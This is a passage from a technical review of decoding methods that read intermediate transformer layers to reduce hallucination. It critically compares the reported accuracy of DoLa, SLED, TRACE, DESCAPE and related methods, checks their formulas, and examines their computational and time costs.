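| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 42.1 → 41.9 | 43.6 → 40.4 |

DoLa made entropy a worse guide to quality on all six models. Its effect on output probability was mixed, and most of the changes were small. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence, which arises when DoLa emphasises certain tokens and distorts the model's original probabilities. On TriviaQA, DoLa lowered the average entropy from 0.13 to 0.05 on LLaMA-2-7B-chat and from 0.80 to 0.41 on Llama3-8B-RLHF. In the British Columbia example, the leading candidates start with similar probabilities, and DoLa raises Victoria's to 86 per cent without adding any information about the answer.

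The study tested SLED only on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, and at least one of its poor results is invalid. Using output probability, the ratio on TriviaQA was −12.7, compared with 63.0 under greedy decoding, but this ratio can't be used to judge SLED's confidence. SLED's average negative log-probability on that dataset was −1,721, which is impossible because no probability exceeds 1. The calculation probably used SLED's adjusted logits as if they were log-probabilities. The entropy-based ratio was also low, 7.8 compared with 49.1, but the paper lists average entropies for every method except SLED, so it is hard to tell whether the same error affected this ratio.

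The accuracy results don't depend on this calculation. On the same model, SLED lowered the TriviaQA score, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, from 11.4 to 10.9, and the translation score BLEU from 17.4 to 14.2. But it solved 47.0 per cent of the HumanEval problems, compared with 34.8 for greedy decoding and 36.6 for DoLa. The gain of 20 problems over greedy decoding is surprising, because SLED made little difference to reasoning elsewhere. Part of it may be luck, since HumanEval has 164 problems and there were six combinations of settings to choose from. DoLa's effect on HumanEval varied by model, with a loss of 6 points on Llama3-8B-RLHF and a gain of 1 on Llama3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3 without the preference training.

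### The same tests side by side

Few of these results can be compared directly. The next table lists cases where at least two papers tested the same method, model and benchmark, including some results from earlier years. In each pair of scores, the first is the baseline and the second is with the method.

| Method and model | Benchmark | Results by paper |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Truthful and informative | ActLCD paper: 37.9 → 51.8; *PruneCD*: 59.8 → 71.2; Ryu and colleagues: 41.6 → 43.0 |
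| DoLa, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | StrategyQA | ActLCD paper: 73.5 → 71.0; *PruneCD*: 73.7 → 71.0 |
| DoLa, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | GSM8K | ActLCD paper: 53.2 → 51.1; *PruneCD*: 51.6 → 50.5 |
| DoLa, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | ActLCD paper: 56.0 → 56.2; He and colleagues: 42.8 → 46.1 |
| SLED, LLaMA-2-7B | MC1 | Original: 33.2 → 34.2; *LayerCake*: 34.2 → 35.1 |
| SLED, LLaMA-2-13B | MC1 | Original: 33.7 → 34.2; *LayerCake*: 34.7 → 35.2 |
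| SLED, LLaMA-3-8B | MC1 | Original: 33.8 → 35.1; *LayerCake*: 34.7 → 36.0 |
| SLED, LLaMA-2-7B | StrategyQA | Original: 61.0 → 61.3; *LayerCake*: 61.0 → 61.3; ActLCD paper: 60.8, without a new baseline |
| END, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Truthful and informative | Original: 51.2 → 74.1; *PruneCD*: 59.8 → 70.7; Ryu and colleagues: 41.6 → 43.1 |
| Activation Decoding, LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Truthful and informative | Original: 55.8 → 59.1; END paper: 39.4 → 46.0 |

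Results agree best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Two groups found that DoLa lowers Mistral's StrategyQA score by about 2.5 points and its GSM8K score by 1 to 2. *LayerCake*, which followed the original scoring, also reproduced SLED's small MC1 gains. Its percentages are slightly higher, probably because it used fewer questions. They correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 790, the number *PruneCD* also used, but not out of the original 817. *LayerCake*'s StrategyQA scores for the two LLaMA 2 models shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because they match the original scores so exactly that they may be copies.

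Scores on open-ended TruthfulQA vary most between papers. With greedy decoding, the same Mistral model scores from 37.9 to 59.8, a difference larger than most of the gains reported in this literature. This is partly because the papers use different judges. In the ActLCD paper, GPT-4o-mini judged truthfulness after being given lists of correct and wrong answers, whereas *PruneCD* used two LLaMA-2-7B models fine-tuned as judges.

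Those judges can score replies too highly. *PruneCD*'s method often made Llama write "I have no comment" followed by a reason for its uncertainty, and the judges counted such replies as both true and informative. This helped the method score 79.0, compared with 37.3 for greedy decoding on the same model. The prompt also affects the measured gain, because an instruction to refuse when unsure lowers the greedy baseline and leaves more room for improvement by any method that discourages refusals.

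The results for DoLa on Llama-3.1-8B probably differ because He and colleagues evidently sampled tokens at random, which let DoLa's filter help. When the ActLCD group used greedy decoding, the baseline scored 13 points higher and DoLa added only 0.2 points, though the prompts may also have differed.

Papers also differ in their choice of layers and tuning data. *PruneCD* ran a validation and reported the better half of the network for DoLa on each benchmark. *ActLCD* chose between the same two halves using validation questions from StrategyQA and GSM8K, and found that the better half depended on the model even within one task. *LayerCake* doesn't give the settings it used for SLED.

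No comparison is available for several important claims. None of these 2025 papers re-ran DeLTa or the extrapolation method of Das and colleagues, and none tested SLED alongside END or Activation Decoding. No other group in this set tested SLED on Gemma 3 or GPT-OSS. The closest independent results to Google's are for Gemma 2 and Mistral in the ActLCD paper, where SLED gained at most 1.3 points on any of the three benchmarks in the first table.

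## 2026: choosing a different correction for each input

DoLa, SLED and the extrapolation in DeLTa favour tokens whose scores rise with depth. That helps only if the correct answer's score rises faster than those of its rivals, and Ranade argues in a preprint of May 2026 that it often doesn't. In some errors, the correct answer ranks first in the early or middle layers and the last layers suppress it, so favouring rising tokens makes the error worse. Ranade's method, TRACE (Trajectory Correction from Cross-layer Evidence), therefore chooses a correction for each question according to how the possible answers rank at every layer.

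### Answers that lead early and lose

One of Ranade's examples is a question about a birthplace. Support for the true answer, Vestfold, is strongest in the earliest layers, and later layers weaken it until the model answers "born in Oslo". DoLa or SLED would push the model further towards Oslo. (The paper gives the question as where Vestfold was born, but Vestfold is a region of Norway, so the question was presumably about a person.)

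In a second example, the question, as the paper words it, is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. "Yes" leads through almost the whole network before the last layers switch to "not both drinks". Ranade counts "yes" as the true answer, but a gin and tonic isn't based on tequila. Either the wording is wrong or TRACE would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Ranade's results for a TruthfulQA question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake are better evidence. All 15 models tested end up preferring a stereotype such as "cunning", but in each one the true answer, that zodiac signs are not correlated with personality, has more support at some earlier layer. In the Qwen and GPT-OSS models, the true answer often has over 80 per cent of the probability in the middle layers.

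In LLaMA-13B and Llama-3.3-70B, however, the true reply peaks at layer 3. Sun found that scores in the lower half of a network depend mostly on an answer's length. Here the true reply is a full sentence and its rivals are mostly adjectives, so the early peak may have little to do with knowledge. The middle-layer peaks are harder to dismiss, but the paper doesn't count how many errors follow this pattern.

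### The table of scores and its effective dimension

TRACE doesn't generate text. It takes a question with a fixed list of answers, runs the model on each answer, and applies the early-layer readout at every layer. An answer's score at a layer is the average log-probability of its tokens there. For the invented British Columbia example, in which each answer is one token, this gives:

| | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 (last) | Layer 30, centred | Layer 31, centred |
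|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.60 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Victoria | −2.17 | −1.33 | −0.80 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Toronto | −3.17 | −4.33 | −5.60 | −1.33 | −2.33 |

The centred columns subtract each layer's average score, since only the differences between answers affect the ranking. TRACE does this for a window of layers from the middle of the network to just before the end. With *X* for the centred table, it computes the eigenvalues λ of *XX*<sup>T</sup>, which measure how much the scores vary along each independent direction. The effective dimension is their participation ratio:

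$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every layer has the same pattern of preferences, differing only in strength or sign, and approaches *k* if the variation is spread evenly over *k* directions. For a window of layers 30 and 31, the eigenvalues are 12.68 and 0.66, and the effective dimension is 13.33²/(12.68² + 0.66²) = 1.10. This is above 1.0015, so TRACE treats this question as having several directions.

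### Taking the layer with the sharpest ranking

When there are several directions, TRACE looks for the layer that separates the answers most decisively. It divides the gap between the top two scores, *m*, by the entropy *H* of the layer's distribution over the answers:

$$D_\ell=\frac{m_\ell}{H_\ell+0.1}$$

In the example, *D* is 3.2 at layer 30, 1.3 at layer 31 and 0.2 at layer 32. TRACE therefore uses layer 30, where Vancouver scores higher, as it does at the last layer, so the answer doesn't change. Vancouver is correct if the question asks for the largest city but not if it asks for the capital, whereas DoLa's answer is correct only for the capital.

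If the consulted layer prefers a different answer, TRACE adopts that answer only if two more conditions hold. Some layer in the window must have a gap at least 2.7 times as large as the last layer's, and the last layer's entropy must exceed 70 per cent of its maximum. Qwen3-14B meets both conditions on one TruthfulQA question, where the true answer leads until the final layer switches to "21 years old". The gap is 0.42 at the last layer and 10.56 at layer 31, so TRACE restores the true answer.

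### Mixing two scores, or returning to layer 0

For questions with only one direction, the correction depends on the model. Ranade computes a number from the trained weights alone, without running the model:

$$I=\frac{\phi_N\,\phi_O}{\phi_K\,\phi_V}$$

Here φ<sub>N</sub> is the average size of the final normalisation weights. The other three terms measure how much the rows of attention matrices vary in size: φ<sub>O</sub> for the output matrix at mid-depth, φ<sub>K</sub> for the key matrix a fifth of the way up, and φ<sub>V</sub> for the value matrix at that same depth relative to mid-depth. Ranade interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the late layers amplify earlier evidence cleanly, and a lower value as a sign that they drift away from it.

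If *I* is above 1, TRACE combines an answer's final score *b* with a second score *t*, which blends the final logits with an average over four depths:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,b+\lambda\,t$$

TRACE uses the second score only if that score separates the top two answers more widely than the final score does. It sets λ to +1 if *t* gives the model's preferred answer a higher score than *b* does, and to −1 otherwise. The result is *t* when λ is +1 and 2*b* − *t* when λ is −1, so neither value averages the two scores.

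The minus sign can make TRACE choose an answer that both scores rank lower. Suppose two answers have final scores *b* of −1.0 and −1.2, and second scores *t*, from the blend over depths, of −1.5 and −2.5. Both scores favour the first answer, but 2*b* − *t* is −0.5 for the first and +0.1 for the second, so TRACE chooses the second. The formula is also a contrast, because it equals *b* + (*b* − *t*) and so favours answers that score higher at the last layer than in the blend. TRACE can therefore rely on the assumption it was meant to replace. The paper reports how often the mixing rule acts, but not how often λ is negative.

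The second score also doesn't quite work as Ranade describes. It is meant to promote tokens whose support grows with depth by giving more weight to their average logit over depths. But when a token's logit has been rising, that average is lower than the final logit, so giving it more weight lowers the token's score.

If *I* is at most 1, TRACE keeps the final answer unless the last layer gives every candidate an average log-probability below −1, a per-token probability of about 37 per cent. In that case, it uses the scores from layer 0, the word embedding. At layer 0 each position holds only its own token, so an answer's score depends on its wording and the last token of the prompt, not on the question. Ranade excludes layer 0 from TRACE's other layer comparisons because its readout reflects the input token, yet uses it here as the "more reliable earlier state". Any gain from this rule must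 come from clues in the answers' wording, not from knowledge that later layers suppressed.

### The claimed results

Ranade tested 15 models from eight families, including LLaMA, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, on TruthfulQA and two parts of a benchmark called HaluEval. In HaluEval-QA the model chooses between one true and one false answer, and in HaluEval-Sum between a true and a false summary. TRACE improved both scores in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.26 points on MC1 and 8.65 on an MC2-style score. The averages by benchmark differ widely:

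| Benchmark | Questions | Mean MC1 gain | Range of MC1 gains | Mean MC2-style gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 1.7 to 13.3 | 4.6 |
| HaluEval-QA | 500 | 13.1 | 1.0 to 43.6 | 13.3 |
| HaluEval-Sum | 500 | 17.0 | 2.0 to 47.2 | 8.1 |

The three Gemma models account for much of the total. Without them, the average MC1 gain over all benchmarks falls to 9.1 points.

HaluEval-Sum has two options per question, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and 13 of the 15 models score below that before any correction. Something about the false summaries, perhaps their length or fluency, must lead the models to choose them more often. When a model does worse than chance, any rule that changes enough answers is likely to help. The last column of the next table gives the score from reversing every answer.

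| HaluEval-Sum, MC1 | Ordinary | TRACE | Every answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 77.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.6 | 58.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.2 | 32.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.4 | 41.2 | 68.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 26.0 | 56.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.0 | 76.6 | 37.0 |

Reversal would beat TRACE on nine of the 15 models, and TRACE still does worse than chance on five. Reversal isn't practical, because it requires knowing beforehand that the model is biased, but the comparison shows that a large gain on this benchmark may not come from recovered knowledge. Gains on HaluEval-QA are more informative for models that start well above 50 per cent, such as the three LLaMA-1 models, which start at 76 to 79 per cent and gain 2 to 5 points.

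The TruthfulQA baselines are also low. TRACE averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, whereas earlier papers usually add them up. The MC1 scores for the first LLaMA models show the difference:

| Model | Ordinary, averaged | TRACE, averaged | Ordinary, earlier papers | DoLa | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 21.7 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 23.0 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 32.1 |
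| LLaMA-30B (or 33B) | 25.0 | 30.1 | 31.7 | 30.5 | 29.9 |

On the largest of these models, TRACE scores below ordinary decoding under the older scoring, so "no regressions" holds against the averaged baseline but not against the best simple way of scoring the answers. Ranade ran the smaller models in 8-bit form, and this difference in numerical precision may also have affected the results. The paper doesn't run DoLa, SLED or any other rival method under its own scoring.

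### What the ablations support

Each question goes through only one of the three corrections, so removing them one at a time shows how much each contributes to the average MC1 gain. Mixing accounts for 7.7 of the 12.3 points, the return to layer 0 for 2.4, and the sharpest layer for 2.1.

The sharpest-layer rule has the best support. It can act only when there are at least three possible answers, so it helps only on TruthfulQA, where it accounts for about 6.3 of the 6.7 points. It overrode the final layer on 37 per cent of the questions there and kept the original answer on most of the rest. This is reasonable evidence that an intermediate layer often ranks TruthfulQA answers better than an uncertain final layer.

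The case for effective dimension is weaker. Every HaluEval question has two answers, which can differ in only one way, so its effective dimension is always 1. On TruthfulQA, about 5 per cent of questions fall below the threshold, and the share is nearly the same for all 15 models. These are probably the questions with two answers. If so, counting the answers would divide the questions the same way as using the eigenvalues, and it would also nearly separate TruthfulQA from HaluEval.

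That separation matters because the corrections don't transfer from one kind of question to the other. Applying the one-direction rules to every question gives an average gain of 9.3 points, compared with 10.2 when TRACE leaves questions with several directions uncorrected. The rules that produce the large HaluEval gains therefore lower TruthfulQA accuracy by about 2.5 points. Das and colleagues' method needed the user to specify the benchmark, whereas TRACE may get much the same information from the number of answers.

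The number computed from the weights seems to pick out the models on which mixing works. Mixing on all 15 models lowers MC1 in eight of the 45 combinations. But with 15 models and many possible weight statistics, a ratio could sort the models correctly by chance, and the paper doesn't test the ratio on other models. The threshold of 1 is also less natural than Ranade suggests. In a model with separate input and output matrices, doubling the final normalisation weights and halving the output matrix would leave every prediction unchanged but double *I*. That would move a value of 0.57, such as Ministral-3-14B's, across the threshold.

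### How Ranade chose the settings

Ranade describes the settings as frozen, meaning that all 45 combinations used the same ones. The choice of settings may still have depended on the test questions, because the paper varies the main thresholds on the same 45 combinations and mentions no separate validation set. Setting the effective-dimension threshold to exactly 1, for instance, made MC1 worse in five combinations, while values from 1.0005 to about 1.05 avoided this.

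The four depths behind the second score also suggest that Ranade may have designed it on Gemma-3-1B, the model with the largest gains, though the paper doesn't mention this. The paper lists the depths as 0.2692, 0.5769, 0.8461 and 1, which are 7/26, 15/26, 22/26 and 26/26, and Gemma-3-1B has 26 layers.

The statistical tests can't correct for such choices. A sign test puts the probability that all 45 gains would be positive by chance at about 3 in 100 trillion. That figure assumes the 45 results are independent, but they come from the same 15 models and three sets of questions.

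The paper's theorem also supports its argument less than its place there suggests. It uses three answers with scores (3, 2, 1) in one reading and (2, 3, 1) in another. Every mixture has the form (3 − λ, 2 + λ, 1), so the third answer can never win, even if another layer strongly prefers it. This proves that mixtures of two given readings can't produce every ranking, but a mixture that includes the other layer could choose the third answer. The theorem also doesn't show that TRACE selects the right layer, and Ranade acknowledges that it doesn't require this particular rule.

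Ranade prepared a package of intermediate results that others can use to rebuild the main table. The evidence for the claims still comes from Ranade's own tests, and a September 2026 comparison of several layer-based methods doesn't include TRACE.

### Penalising tokens that depend too much on the middle layers

Ryu and colleagues, who ran that comparison, built a method called DESCAPE that works on generated text and decides token by token whether to intervene. It doesn't read predictions from intermediate layers. Instead, it measures how much a block of layers contributes to the final prediction. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, or MLP, which earlier research links to the recall of facts. Ryu and colleagues set the MLP outputs in a block of layers to zero and compare a token's probability with and without them:

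$$\delta(v)=\log p(v)-\log p_{\mathrm{ablated}}(v)$$

The block of layers with the largest effect on correct answers was 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The signal δ was high for names, numbers and other factual tokens and close to zero for function words. It also reached extreme values more often on hallucinated tokens than on other tokens.

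A simple contrast between the full and the weakened model would reward a high δ without limit. DESCAPE rewards moderate values and penalises extreme ones:

$$\mathrm{score}(v)=\log p(v)-0.5\max(0,\delta-3)+\begin{cases}0.3 & \text{if } 0.5\le\delta<3\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At δ = 3, the full model gives the token 20 times the probability that the weakened model does. A token with δ = 5 loses 1 from its score, equivalent to cutting its probability by 63 per cent. Computing δ exactly requires running the model a second time for every token, so Ryu and colleagues train a small network to estimate it from one hidden state and the candidate token.

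DESCAPE also uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers (here five) and extends the best ones. Ordinary beam search is therefore a fairer baseline than greedy decoding. The cells give results for greedy decoding, beam search and DESCAPE.

| Model | Truthful and informative | FActScore | TriviaQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4 / 44.9 / 48.5 | 47.1 / 44.9 / 67.2 | 35.7 / 53.6 / 39.8 |
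| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 41.6 / 42.6 / 43.4 | 47.0 / 48.2 / 47.9 | 35.2 / 41.2 / 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.7 / 41.5 / 42.2 | 40.7 / 41.4 / 40.8 | 48.1 / 48.4 / 49.6 |

The only large gain over beam search is the 22-point difference in Llama's FActScore in the main test, and the signal may explain only a small part of it. In the ablation, on a sample of 100 prompts, DESCAPE scored 57.8 with both the penalty and the bonus switched off, and the full method scored 61.6.

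The TruthfulQA gains are also within the range of variation between runs, since two runs of the full method on 100 questions in the same ablation scored 52.8 and 48.2. Using the exact δ instead of the estimate gave slightly lower scores on all three models, which is odd if the signal itself causes the improvement. On TriviaQA, Llama does much worse with DESCAPE than with beam search. Ryu and colleagues attribute such losses partly to longer answers, since telling the models to give only a short phrase raised DESCAPE's exact-match scores on every model.

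### Bypassing the last layers

In *Deeper is Not Always Better*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), collaborating with Alibaba's Qwen team, take up the idea of late suppression for reasoning tasks. They describe a pattern they call Guess-Refine-Perturb, in which early layers form a rough guess, middle layers refine it, and the final layers can disturb the result by pushing it towards generic words or words that the model's later training encouraged. They attribute this disturbance to training meant to make a model helpful and well behaved, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

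Their method, Confident Decoding, searches backwards from the last layer, uses entropy to choose a nearby layer with a more confident prediction, and picks the next token from that layer. On TruthfulQA, Das and colleagues instead subtracted a low-entropy layer's prediction because they suspected it was overconfident. In the British Columbia example, layer 30 has the lowest entropy, and choosing it gives Vancouver, while subtracting its prediction gives Victoria.

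*Deeper is Not Always Better* reports tests on Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. The largest gains include 6.5 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 9.4 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. In the summary, one of the researchers also claims a gain of up to 22.4% on one difficulty level of Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 6.5 points means about 13 more correct answers.

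The theoretical guarantee holds only if disturbance from the model's later training dominates the last layers. If those layers are still doing useful work, the guarantee doesn't apply. DeLTa improved results on StrategyQA by smoothing out sudden changes near the end of the network, which is consistent with the idea that late changes can harm reasoning. Li and colleagues likewise trace hallucinations to the deeper layers, and their decoder skips the layers most prone to them.

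In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) instead use the layers to detect possible falsehoods. They hypothesise that a passage is less likely to be true if its internal representation is unstable from layer to layer. However, instability alone may be an ambiguous sign. In the DoLa paper's example about Wole Soyinka's Nobel Prize, the predictions for the name and date kept changing until the upper layers, although the statement was true.

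When a model barely knows a fact, there may be nothing to recover. *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026) tested 24 layer-contrast settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among settings that preserved at least 97 per cent of the correct answers, the best had a net gain of only two to four answers. One setting for Mistral-7B fixed three errors and broke six correct answers. With a stronger contrast, one setting for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model preserved just 1 per cent of the correct answers.

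*The Alignment Paradox* attributes this to intermediate layers lacking information about rare facts, so subtracting their predictions only adds noise. The test doesn't cover TRACE, which would mostly leave confident answers unchanged, or Confident Decoding, which replaces the last layer's prediction instead of contrasting it. The results are also compatible with the gains in *Deeper is Not Always Better*, because a model may reach a good intermediate step in a calculation and then lose it, while a fact it never learned is missing from every layer.

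## What the methods cost in computation and time

Even a small gain in accuracy may be worthwhile if it takes almost no extra computation or time. Published running times for these methods range from 1 per cent more than ordinary decoding to five times as much, although the DoLa, SLED and END papers all call their extra running time negligible.

### The arithmetic of a readout

Each early-layer readout multiplies a hidden state by the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-7B the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary 32,000 tokens, so one readout takes 131 million multiplications. Ordinary decoding does this once per new token, at the last layer. A method that reads all the layers of a 32-layer model does it 31 more times:

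| Multiplications per new token | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the hidden state | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 128,256 |
| One readout | 0.13 billion | 0.53 billion |
| 31 extra readouts | 4.1 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Ordinary decoding | 6.6 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Increase | 61% | 217% |

The figure for ordinary decoding counts one multiplication for each weight the model uses. It leaves out the input embeddings, which the model only looks up, and the attention layers' comparisons with earlier text, which increase with the length of the text.

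Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than LLaMA-2-7B, but its vocabulary is four times as large, so reading every layer more than triples the arithmetic. Methods that added little computation on 2023 models can therefore add much more on newer ones.

Some methods read only some of the model's layers. DoLa usually reads eight candidate layers on a 32-layer model, which adds about 16 per cent to LLaMA-2-7B's arithmetic. DeLTa's longest window adds six readouts, which increase Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic by 42 per cent. Activation Decoding reads one layer at each prompt position before generation starts, which adds only about 2 per cent to the work of processing the prompt on LLaMA-2-7B.

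### Why time need not grow in proportion

When a model generates one text at a time, memory speed usually limits it more than arithmetic speed does. For each new token, the GPU (the processor that runs the model) has to read all the weights from its memory. At 16 bits per weight, that is 13 gigabytes for LLaMA-2-7B. An RTX A6000 reads 768 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 17 milliseconds. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports 26.0 milliseconds per token on this GPU for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model of about the same size.

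The time that readouts add can depend more on how they are programmed than on how many there are. The output matrix of LLaMA-2-7B is only 0.26 gigabytes, and one read of it can serve all the layers. A program that collects the 32 hidden states and multiplies them by the matrix together adds well under a millisecond. A program that handles the layers one after another may read the matrix 31 extra times, which takes about 11 milliseconds on the A6000. For Llama-3.1-8B, the extra reads would take about 42 milliseconds, twice the minimum for an entire ordinary decoding step.

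*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) shows how little time the readouts can take. On eight A100 GPUs processing four texts at once, ordinary decoding took 6.03 milliseconds per token, including 0.08 for the output matrix. DoLa increased the total by 3 per cent. The time for the output matrix rose to 0.15 milliseconds, and the time for the final stage, in which the program picks the token, rose from 0.18 to 0.38, probably because DoLa compares the layers' distributions there.

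This advantage shrinks when a server handles many texts together, because it reads the weights once for all of them and arithmetic takes a larger share of the time. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* introduces Latent Exploration Decoding, which also reads intermediate layers but is meant to make reasoning more varied. With 128 texts at once on eight H100 GPUs, it produced 91.8 per cent as many tokens per second as ordinary decoding. DoLa was substantially less efficient in that test, so the 3 per cent measured with four texts is a poor guide to how much it slows a busy server.

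*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that DoLa's slowdown relative to greedy decoding stayed the same from 128 to 1,024 generated tokens when Llama2-7B ran on one A6000, processing one text at a time.

### Readouts that a program can skip

DeLTa can avoid almost all of the extra arithmetic. Its candidate filter depends only on the last layer, so a program can apply the filter first and then compute logits from earlier layers only for the tokens that pass. If the top token has a probability of 50 per cent, for example, every other token needs at least 5 per cent to pass, so at most ten others can pass. For 11 tokens, a readout on Llama-3.1-8B takes about 45,000 multiplications instead of 525 million.

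Even those readouts can shrink to one. DeLTa weights the layers in the same way for every token, and each layer's logits are the output matrix *W* times that layer's normalised hidden state, here called *u*<sub>j</sub>. The program can therefore add up the hidden states first:

$$\sum_j w_j\,W u_j = W\Big(\sum_j w_j\,u_j\Big)$$

The result is the same, apart from rounding, and needs one multiplication by the selected rows however many layers the window contains.

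This shortcut doesn't work for DoLa or END, which use probabilities from the earlier layers, because a token's probability at any layer depends on the logits of all the tokens at that layer. Wu and colleagues use the filter to reduce computation in the later steps, since they then need to calculate entropy for only a few of the 32,000 tokens, but they still have to compute the readouts.

SLED has a different avoidable cost. Zhang and colleagues cut it to the top *k* tokens to save time, but the cosine similarities don't require comparing every pair of tokens. The average rise in the numerator is the same for all tokens, and the length of the second vector is also easy to get:

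$$\lVert P_n-e_i\rVert^2=\sum_j P_n(j)^2-2P_n(i)+1$$

A program can compute the shared sums once per layer and then needs only a few operations for each token. Keeping only the top *k* tokens would still affect accuracy, but speed would no longer be a strong reason to do it.

### The measured times

The next table lists the published measurements in milliseconds per token, with the hardware and the batch size (the number of texts processed at once) where available. The baseline is always the model's ordinary decoding. Wu and colleagues' figures are converted from tokens per second.

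| Method | Model and set-up | Ordinary | With method | Extra time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | LLaMA-7B | 45.4 | 48.0 | 6% | Chuang and colleagues |
| DoLa | LLaMA-2 7B / 13B / 70B, all earlier layers | 23.6 / 30.4 / 82.6 | 29.9 / 39.6 / 136.4 | 27 / 30 / 65% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DoLa | LLaMA-2 7B / 13B / 70B | 25.4 / 33.1 / 129.9 | 28.2 / 37.2 / 138.9 | 11 / 13 / 7% | Wu and colleagues |
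| DoLa | LLaMA-2-7B-chat, one A800 | | | 33% | Chen and colleagues |
| DoLa | LLaVA-1.5-7B, RTX A6000 | 26.0 | 34.2 | 32% | *Revisit What You See* |
| DoLa | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RTX A6000 | 72.3 | 82.6 | 14% | *Revisit What You See* |
| DoLa | Eight A100s, batch of 4 | 6.03 | 6.21 | 3% | *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* |
| Activation Decoding | LLaMA-2-7B-chat, one A800 | | | 23% | Chen and colleagues |
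| Entropy-guided extrapolation | LLaMA-7B | 45.4 | 49.3 | 9% | Das and colleagues |
| SLED, *k* = 5 | LLaMA-2 7B / 13B / 70B | 23.6 / 30.4 / 82.6 | 30.4 / 39.6 / 138.3 | 29 / 30 / 67% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SLED, *k* = 20 | Same | Same | 31.2 / 41.1 / 140.2 | 32 / 35 / 70% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SLED, *k* = 50 | Same | Same | 32.7 / 43.3 / 143.1 | 38 / 42 / 73% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SLED, *k* = 100 | Same | Same | 34.6 / 45.1 / 148.9 | 46 / 48 / 80% | Zhang and colleagues |
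| END | LLaMA-2 7B / 13B / 70B | 25.4 / 33.1 / 129.9 | 27.7 / 36.6 / 138.5 | 9 / 11 / 7% | Wu and colleagues |
| DeLTa | Qwen2.5-7B, RTX 6000 Ada or A6000 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 41% | He and colleagues |
| DeLTa | Mistral-7B-v0.1, same GPUs | 37.1 | 135.1 | 264% | He and colleagues |
| DeLTa | Llama-3.1-8B, same GPUs | 30.3 | 153.9 | 408% | He and colleagues |
| TRACE | 15 models, one H200 | | | 33 to 242%, mean 127% | Ranade |

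DoLa's overhead ranges from 3 to 65 per cent in the table, and Chuang and colleagues found as little as 1 per cent across their four model sizes. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the number of candidate layers. On a 7B model, Chuang and colleagues measured 2.6 extra milliseconds and Wu and colleagues measured 2.8. Zhang and colleagues let DoLa use all earlier layers and measured 6.3. The same added time is also a smaller percentage of a slower baseline.

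That choice of layers matters for the best-known claim about SLED's speed, Rashtchian and Juan's statement that it takes only minimal extra time, about 4 per cent more than DoLa. This matches the results for *k* = 20 on the two smaller models, but the version of DoLa tested was already 27 to 30 per cent slower than greedy decoding on those models. SLED takes 29 to 80 per cent longer than greedy decoding. The SLED paper puts the increase over DoLa at 0.1 to 10 per cent, but its own figures reach 16 per cent for the 7B model at *k* = 100.

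In the SLED paper, reading all the layers slows the 70B model by a larger proportion than it slows the smaller models. This is unexpected, because a bigger model spends a smaller share of its work on the output matrix. One possible reason is that a 70B model doesn't fit on a single GPU at 16 bits, so the program may have to move hidden states between GPUs.

Das and colleagues report exactly the same times for greedy decoding and DoLa as Chuang and colleagues. If they copied these figures instead of measuring them again, the 9 per cent may partly reflect different hardware. Their other results suggest that the extrapolation itself adds little time when it is rare. On LLaMA-7B, the slowdown was 9.7 per cent on FACTOR, where the method extrapolated fewer than 2 per cent of tokens, and 8.2 per cent on TruthfulQA, where it extrapolated 10 per cent. The method needs readouts from the last three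 layers at every token to decide whether to extrapolate. Extrapolating at every token increased the time drastically.

Chen and colleagues timed Activation Decoding on 722 questions from Natural Questions. It took 7.3 per cent less time than DoLa, which they attribute to not having to compare layers. Its overhead of 23 per cent is still surprisingly high for a method that, after the prompt, only looks up a stored entropy for each token. Inefficient code may be part of the reason.

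### DeLTa's slowdown and TRACE's extra passes

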